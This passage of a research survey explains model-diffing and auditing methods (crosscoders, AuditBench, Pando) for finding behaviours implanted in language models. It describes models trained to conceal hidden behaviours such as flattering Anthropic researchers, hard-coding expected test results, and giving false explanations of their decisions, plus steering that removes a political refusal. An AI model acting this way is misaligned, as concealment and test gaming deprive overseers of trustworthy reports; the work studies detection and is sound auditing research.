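Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when both models have it. One reason is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with fⱼ fixed at 1. For a concept of strength b, training sets the direction's length t to minimise ½(b − t)² + μt, which gives t = b − μ, or 0 if that is negative. With μ = 0.5, the chat direction has length 0.5 and the base direction has length 0, so Δ = 1. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.8 and the feature would not count as chat-only.

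The other reason is latent decoupling. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025) gives the example of a concept that has the same direction in both models but appears on partly different texts. The crosscoder should learn a shared feature for the texts where both models have the concept, plus one feature for each model's remaining texts. But it can also learn just two features, one for each model, that each cover all the texts where that model has the concept. On a text where both models have it, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for a shared feature with two directions of length 1, and (0 + 1) + (1 + 0) = 2 for two separate features, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

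Minder and colleagues use Latent Scaling to detect false labels. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the best multiples of the chat direction are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the base model and 1/0.5 = 2 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.4, which is the concept's true relative strength. Computing separate ratios for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses can distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

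The researchers applied this test to Gemma 2, an openly available model with 2 billion parameters. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed. To correct this, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features use up two of the fixed number of places when one shared feature would use only one. The corrected crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, and most of them passed.

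Many of the features were easy to interpret. One responded strongly to the question "When were you scared?" and only weakly to "When are people scared?", so it seems to mark questions about the chatbot itself. Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request.

### Do the chat-only features matter?

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting the model's output. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activations in a middle layer, added the chat-only features and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities, to measure how far this hybrid's next-word probabilities were from the chat model's. They used the same hybrid without the added features as a baseline.

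They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by Δ and compared the top half with the bottom half. At the start of the responses, where the two models differ most, the top half from the corrected crosscoder reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking its features by Latent Scaling instead gave results nearly as good as the corrected crosscoder's. The original crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but they were mislabeled.

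The features are far from a full account of the difference. Giving all of them their chat directions reduced the divergence by 78% at the start of the responses but by only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did. Of the chat-only features, 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these markers alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Some of the features may therefore reflect the format of a conversation, which has little meaning for a base model.

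The test shows that the features help produce the chat model's answers, but nobody can count the differences the method misses without a list of the true differences between the two models, and no such list exists. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new feature from an old one that fine-tuning made active on different texts, so their results don't settle whether fine-tuning creates features or re-weights them.

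Ciaperoni and colleagues did a similar replacement on a small language model with 24 layers and a copy fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. On 15 prompts, the two models' representations were similar in the early layers and differed most in the third-to-last layer. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations in that layer with the original's, its answers became more like the original's. They take this as evidence that the layer is involved in the harmful advice. But the original model's first 22 layers produced the substituted activations, and only two layers of the fine-tuned model come after them. The answers would probably have become more like the original's whichever of those 22 layers contained the important change. Repeating the replacement at other layers would show whether this layer differs from the rest.

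### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate directions for each model, so the two models can have different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use this to compare language models from different companies. Anthropic presented the work as a comparison tool for safety audits. The ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because they help reconstruct the activations of both models. Even the 500 features most specific to one model still had a nonzero direction in the other. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, introduced in the paper, therefore reserves some features for each model and fixes their direction in the other model at zero.

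To test their new crosscoder against a known answer, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new crosscoder recovered more of these 102 concepts than two earlier designs but generally raised more false alarms. Some of the features it labelled as exclusive to one model represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can check a false alarm but not a difference that the tool never flagged. The label "exclusive" is therefore weak evidence by itself. The design also sets aside a fixed share of the features for each model, however many real differences there are, so even two nearly identical models could have features labelled as exclusive.

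For real models, they check the label differently. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then steer both models, which means adding the direction to their activations while they generate text. A third language model rates how similar the effects are, and a feature whose effects are completely different gets the maximum exclusivity score of 5. Features from the new crosscoder received this score more often than the most one-sided features from the ordinary crosscoder. However, a poor translation would also produce different effects, so a score of 5 doesn't prove that the second model lacks the feature.

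The best-known results are three features that change politically or legally sensitive behaviour:

| Feature and model | Effect of suppressing it | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment, in Qwen3-8B | discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do | makes strongly pro-government statements |
| American exceptionalism, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no notable effect | asserts American superiority |
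| Copyright refusal, in GPT-OSS-20B | attempts to write the protected text, but mostly invents it | refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe |

Suppressing a feature gives better evidence that a model uses it than amplifying it does. Qwen's refusal disappeared when the researchers suppressed the first feature, so it appears to depend on that feature. Amplification shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour. Llama's ordinary answers were already balanced, so there was little to suppress, and the feature for American exceptionalism may play no part in them. Steering the other model with the translated political features had almost no effect in either case.

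These results don't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and Llama may still contain information about the party's positions. Steering also doesn't show where a behaviour came from. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes that the behaviour could be a deliberate choice by the developer or an accident of the training data.

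The tool can flag thousands of features in one comparison, and most of them don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers used automatic descriptions to pick out potentially worrying features before steering. They expected the ideological features from earlier research, but the copyright feature was new to them, so it is the best evidence that the tool can reveal something unsuspected. The results also vary between training runs. In five runs with different random starts or numbers of reserved features, the party-alignment feature appeared every time and the American one four times. Narrower features, such as one for the political status of Hong Kong, appeared in two or three runs.

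Crosscoders are less promising for comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned copy. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a known problem whose name suggests duplicates in the two exclusive sets. They don't yet know why crosscoders perform poorly on these pairs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the design to narrow fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that such fine-tuning can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text.

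## Language models fine-tuned to carry a hidden behaviour

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between a base model and a chat model, so researchers can't count the ones a crosscoder misses. They can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a language model to behave in one particular way and asking an auditor who doesn't know about the behaviour to find it. The implanted behaviour might be a habit of flattering users or a slight preference for one country's interests in policy discussions. Researchers often call a model built for such tests a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

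### How an audit measures a tool

The researchers first check that the altered model shows the behaviour more often than the original. An auditor then investigates the altered model and describes what it thinks the training changed, and a judge who knows the answer grades the description. Both the auditor and the judge are usually language models, partly because a human auditor can't repeat an audit after learning the answer. To test a tool, researchers run the same audit with and without it:

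uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose an auditor with a sparse autoencoder identifies the hidden behaviour in 60% of audits, and an auditor that can only chat with the model identifies it in 55%. The autoencoder has then added just 5 percentage points.

The result also depends on whether the auditor has the original model. An auditor with both models, such as a developer checking its own fine-tuning, can subtract one from the other to remove what they have in common. An outside auditor may have only the altered model, in which case every odd behaviour is a candidate for the hidden one, including those that the original already had.

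### Traces of narrow training in the activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

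The researchers ran each pair on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

δⱼ = average over the texts of [h(altered, j) − h(original, j)]

where h is the model's activation in a middle layer at token j. To see what the average picks up, suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations on every text, plus a change that depends on the text. The second kind of change points in many directions and largely cancels over 10,000 texts, so the constant vector remains. A behaviour that changed the activations on only one text in a thousand would contribute only a thousandth of that change to the average.

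An auditor can't interpret a list of numbers directly, so the researchers turned the vector δ into words in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt made of repeated words, which leads the model to continue with a word that matches the vector. For the cat-loving model, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also steered the altered model with the vector. When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer recommended high-growth stocks.

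Agents based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had been trained for. Those without access to the activation differences received ordinary answers to the 20 prompts that the researchers used for steering.

| Agent | Further prompts sent to both models | Broad objective found (%) | Most details found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
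| Without them | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The first percentage is for a grade of at least 2 out of 5, and the second for a grade of at least 4. For a model with false beliefs about baking, a 2 requires only that the agent name baking as the topic. Higher grades require it to identify specific false facts, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. The 91% therefore mostly reflects the agent's success at naming the topic of the training data.

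For ten of the models with false beliefs, the researchers replaced the original chat model in the comparison with the base model it came from. The difference then also included all the chat training, a much larger change than the fine-tuning, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected overfitting. If all the training documents are about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the altered model's activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

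h′ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(altered), with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

For example, suppose δ points along the first coordinate. If the original activation is (1, 5) and the altered one is (3, 2), the result is (1, 2). The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the constant vector had been useful there. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation predicts. For the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than the effect of replacing activations along unrelated directions.

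Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. One web text for every ten training documents was enough to weaken it considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent's grades averaged above 2. The false beliefs also weakened in a small Llama model, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Since the trace faded more than the beliefs did, the trace can't be the only mechanism behind them.

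A tool can therefore do well in such an audit by detecting that the model was narrowly trained, without revealing how the model produces the behaviour. Researchers could distinguish these two abilities by also testing the tool on a matched clean model. For the baking example, they would fine-tune the same original model on the same number of documents with correct baking advice. If the tool named baking for both models, it would have found the topic of the training but not the false beliefs.

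### Comparing only the outputs

An auditor who can't see the activations can still compare what the two models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and compared them in two ways. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups the recurring ones into hypotheses, such as "the altered model gives more harmful advice". The other passes the answers through a separate language model with a sparse autoencoder and selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers.

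They tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the described behaviour occurs

accuracy = share of those prompts on which the hypothesis points to the right model

Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. This hypothesis was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4%. Combining accuracy and frequency into a single score can obscure such a finding. For example, the number of right attributions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of prompts, equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 3.4% here. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt but was right only 51.7% of the time would get the same score.

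Neither method detected that the second altered model assumes the user is a woman. They instead picked up that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the answers, so no method that used only these answers could have detected it. Other prompts or access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

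The language-model method also detected that the model trained on financial advice gave much shorter answers than the original, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. An auditor could tell the two models apart just by counting words, which is another reason to require auditors to describe the behaviour.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start from the change in the weights. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which makes an altered model answer a question about its own fine-tuning. They fine-tune one original model M in thousands of different ways to get models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known answer yᵢ to the question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?". They then train a single adapter A for all these models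 by minimising

loss(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ with A)

The adapter should then also work on an unseen altered model, as long as that model comes from the same original. The adapted model cannot access the original when it answers, but the adapter has learned from many altered versions of the original.

In the first test, each altered model refers to a hidden topic, such as basketball, whenever the user's message starts with a secret code. The changes to the weights are as simple as possible: in each layer, the change is a rank-1 matrix. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. In the second test, each model had learned 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters:

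| Adapter | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None, the model only receives the question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Asking 20 ordinary questions without the secret code also revealed little about the topic (average grade 1.38). The adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the code and asked 20 questions. It also worked when an invisible character replaced the code (4.66), so it had not just learned to recognise changes that involve codes.

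But each adapter was almost useless for the other task. The trained reader of Cardozo and colleagues has the same problem, because it was also trained on models with the cue it later had to detect. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect doesn't know which adapter to train. The adapter for hidden topics was also trained only on models with a hidden topic, so its answer for a model without one might be a false alarm.

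An adapter trained to report the secret code gave no correct answer for any of the 100 test models in each of five model families and sizes. The first three digits identified the code, so a guess would be right once in 1,000 attempts, and no successes in 500 attempts is consistent with guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the code may be inherently harder. They compare it with a program that prints "yes" only for one secret password. Anyone reading the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding the password may be very difficult. An auditor can thus use the adapter to learn what the model does, but not when it does it, which is a large part of the mechanism.

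### Asking the model

Goel and colleagues needed thousands of labelled models to train their adapter. It is much simpler to ask the altered model why it behaves as it does, and Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested how accurate the answers are. They gave GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, the invented preferences of 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i has a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher total

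Σᵢ ωᵢ × (value of attribute i, on a common scale)

Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −80 and ceiling height a weight of 40, and two flats are equal in every other attribute. A flat with a floor area of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.2 scores −72 + 8 = −64, and one with a floor area of 0.3 and a ceiling height of 0.5 scores −24 + 20 = −4, so he chooses the smaller flat. The fine-tuning data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights behind them.

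For the verification test, the researchers had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models then reported, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how these reports correlated with the learned weights.

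| Model that reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models serve as the control. If common sense were enough to guess the weights, the original models' reports would also correlate with them, so the fine-tuned models must have got the information from the fine-tuning. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²), so an auditor relying on them could easily be wrong about a particular attribute.

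Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report more accurately by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. Because the weights are random, one character's weights can't be inferred from another's. The training also helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had not implanted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could account for part of these correlations, because the preferences that the models assign to such characters probably follow it.

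Accurate reports don't prove that a model observes its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect or whether training on the choices incidentally taught them matching descriptions. In the second case, the descriptions would be another learned behaviour, and nothing would guarantee that they keep matching the choices.

### Audits without the original model

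A model may not disclose its problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, that don't admit to their hidden behaviour when asked directly. Four models share each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is expressing scepticism of AI regulation whenever a user brings up specific legislation. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from 40,000 documents that describe it.

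The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, has access to the altered model but not the original. In every audit, it can chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 audits.

| Additional tool | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |
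| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9 |
| Fixing the start of the model's answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2 |
| Having the model continue plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0 |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chatting. In two thirds of the audits where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

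Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. One model had been trained on documents to be sceptical about regulation, and without a tool the agent detected this in only 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 with text continuation using automatic prompts.

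Evidence from a tool doesn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One model writes programs that pass a set of tests by hard-coding the expected results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty made the agent's investigations worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort pursuing them.

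Audit success varied widely with how the models acquired their behaviour. In the easiest group, whose models had learned from documents, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across the tools. In the hardest group, whose models had learned from conversations, the average was 22.2%, and no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chatting. The groups also differ in a later stage of training, so the difference between documents and conversations doesn't explain the whole gap.

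Text continuation with automatic prompts succeeded in 86.6% of audits in the easiest group. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can probably generate more of them, so the tool may be recovering the training data. Similarly, when the model that favours Anthropic's researchers was prompted to write a user's message, it generated messages from fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer. As with the activation differences, the auditor learns what the training was about and then confirms the behaviour by chatting with the model.

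The success rates may also be a little too low. Llama already had some habits before the fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. If an agent reports one of these, the judge counts it as a failure even though the report is correct. An agent that could compare the fine-tuned model with the original could rule such habits out.

### Reading the model or getting it to tell

A tool that helps an auditor may reveal something inside the model, or it may only prompt the model to disclose what a good question would also have brought out. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separate these two possibilities by controlling what the model says about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten properties, and a random decision tree determines the correct decision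 from one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give confident explanations that name only irrelevant properties, and the rest learned no explanations.

The auditor sees ten inputs with the model's decisions and has to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. It may also see the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The auditor already knows the subject of the decisions, so a trace of the training topic would not help it. It needs to know which properties the model uses and how.

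| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation taught (%) | Correct explanation taught (%) | False explanation taught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

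The percentages are the accuracy of the auditor's predictions, with a margin of about two points either way. When the model explains itself correctly, its explanation is the best source of information. Otherwise, only the gradient and relevance patching, another method that gives each property a relevance score, consistently improve the predictions. The logit lens, which converts activations in intermediate layers into words, does not reliably improve them, and neither do sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing, which tries to follow the computation from feature to feature.

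Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the ten known decisions, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the explanation V already reveals the whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can help. The limit is loose in practice, because a gain of 5 points would require only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 units of information, out of a possible 0.69 for an evenly balanced decision.

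The accuracies understate how much relevance patching reveals, because the auditor must also work out the tree's thresholds. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored how well the auditor identified the relevant properties, penalising both omissions and wrong additions. For the models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%.

To find out why the other tools failed, they examined what determines the importance score each tool gives a property. For relevance patching, whether the property belongs to the model's rule explained an additional 55% of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, it explained about 2%, while 47% depended on which property was being scored. The logit lens might, for instance, score colour higher than price in every model, even those that don't use colour. Its scores reflect what the input is about, so it would give similar results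 for two models with different rules.

These models are small, their rules are artificial, and the auditor can't choose which decisions to see. Zhong and colleagues still find the failures worrying because a real audit would be harder.

### Do the results carry over to natural behaviours?

Most behaviours that worry developers don't come from a few thousand documents on one subject. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models that nobody had altered for the purpose. For example, when explaining a program with the function randomNum(max, min), one Gemma model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. The input names caused the mistake, which the model made in 26 of 30 attempts but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b.

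Thousands of experiments that edit a conversation and measure how often a model's behaviour changes provide known answers without any fine-tuning. An agent sees the conversation and a claim about an edit, for example that renaming the inputs would change the model's answer, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Some agents also had one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a model that describes activations in ordinary language.

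None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models, or with agents from any of three companies. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what an auditor can look for. In a narrowly fine-tuned model, the implanted behaviour often shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in the guessing game. In the natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt and the auditor has to find out what it does. The descriptions of activations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection between them for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had an effect.

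Besides using behaviours that arose naturally, this test gives the agent a different task. In the audits, the agent has to discover the behaviour, whereas here it knows the behaviour and judges a proposed cause. A tool might help with discovering a behaviour but not with judging its cause. Karvonen and colleagues address this objection by looking at four published cases in which descriptions of activations had suggested a cause to researchers. A language model could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone. Four cases are few, and running the same prediction test on implanted behaviours would be more convincing. If the tools helped there, the difference in task could not explain why they didn't help with natural behaviours.

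Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same kind of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. So in this task the improvement came from the training data, and the models' self-reports showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

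Comparing outputs has had some success in finding a difference that nobody implanted for a test. Kempf and colleagues applied their two methods to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both methods showed that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's. But a change in formatting is easy to see in the answers, unlike the assumption about the user's gender.

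Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily interpretability methods can explain a model with an implanted behaviour depends strongly on how the model was trained. The gap between the groups in AuditBench is consistent with this. A tool may therefore succeed on one set of altered models because their training method happened to make them easy to explain.

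Researchers disagree about how to make the models more realistic. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studies models altered with medical questions, advises against mixing in chat data. The two recommendations concern different kinds of text, so both could be right. The later paper prefers training on pairs of better and worse answers to training on good answers alone, and it recommends moving the altered weights back towards the original, for instance to

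θ = θ(original) + λ (θ(altered) − θ(original)), with λ between 0 and 1

A smaller λ keeps the model closer to the original but may weaken the behaviour. The paper scores its models on several signs of realism and finds that these scores correlate with audit results, but it doesn't show that greater realism causes the differences in those results. It also warns that researchers could raise the scores without making the models more realistic.
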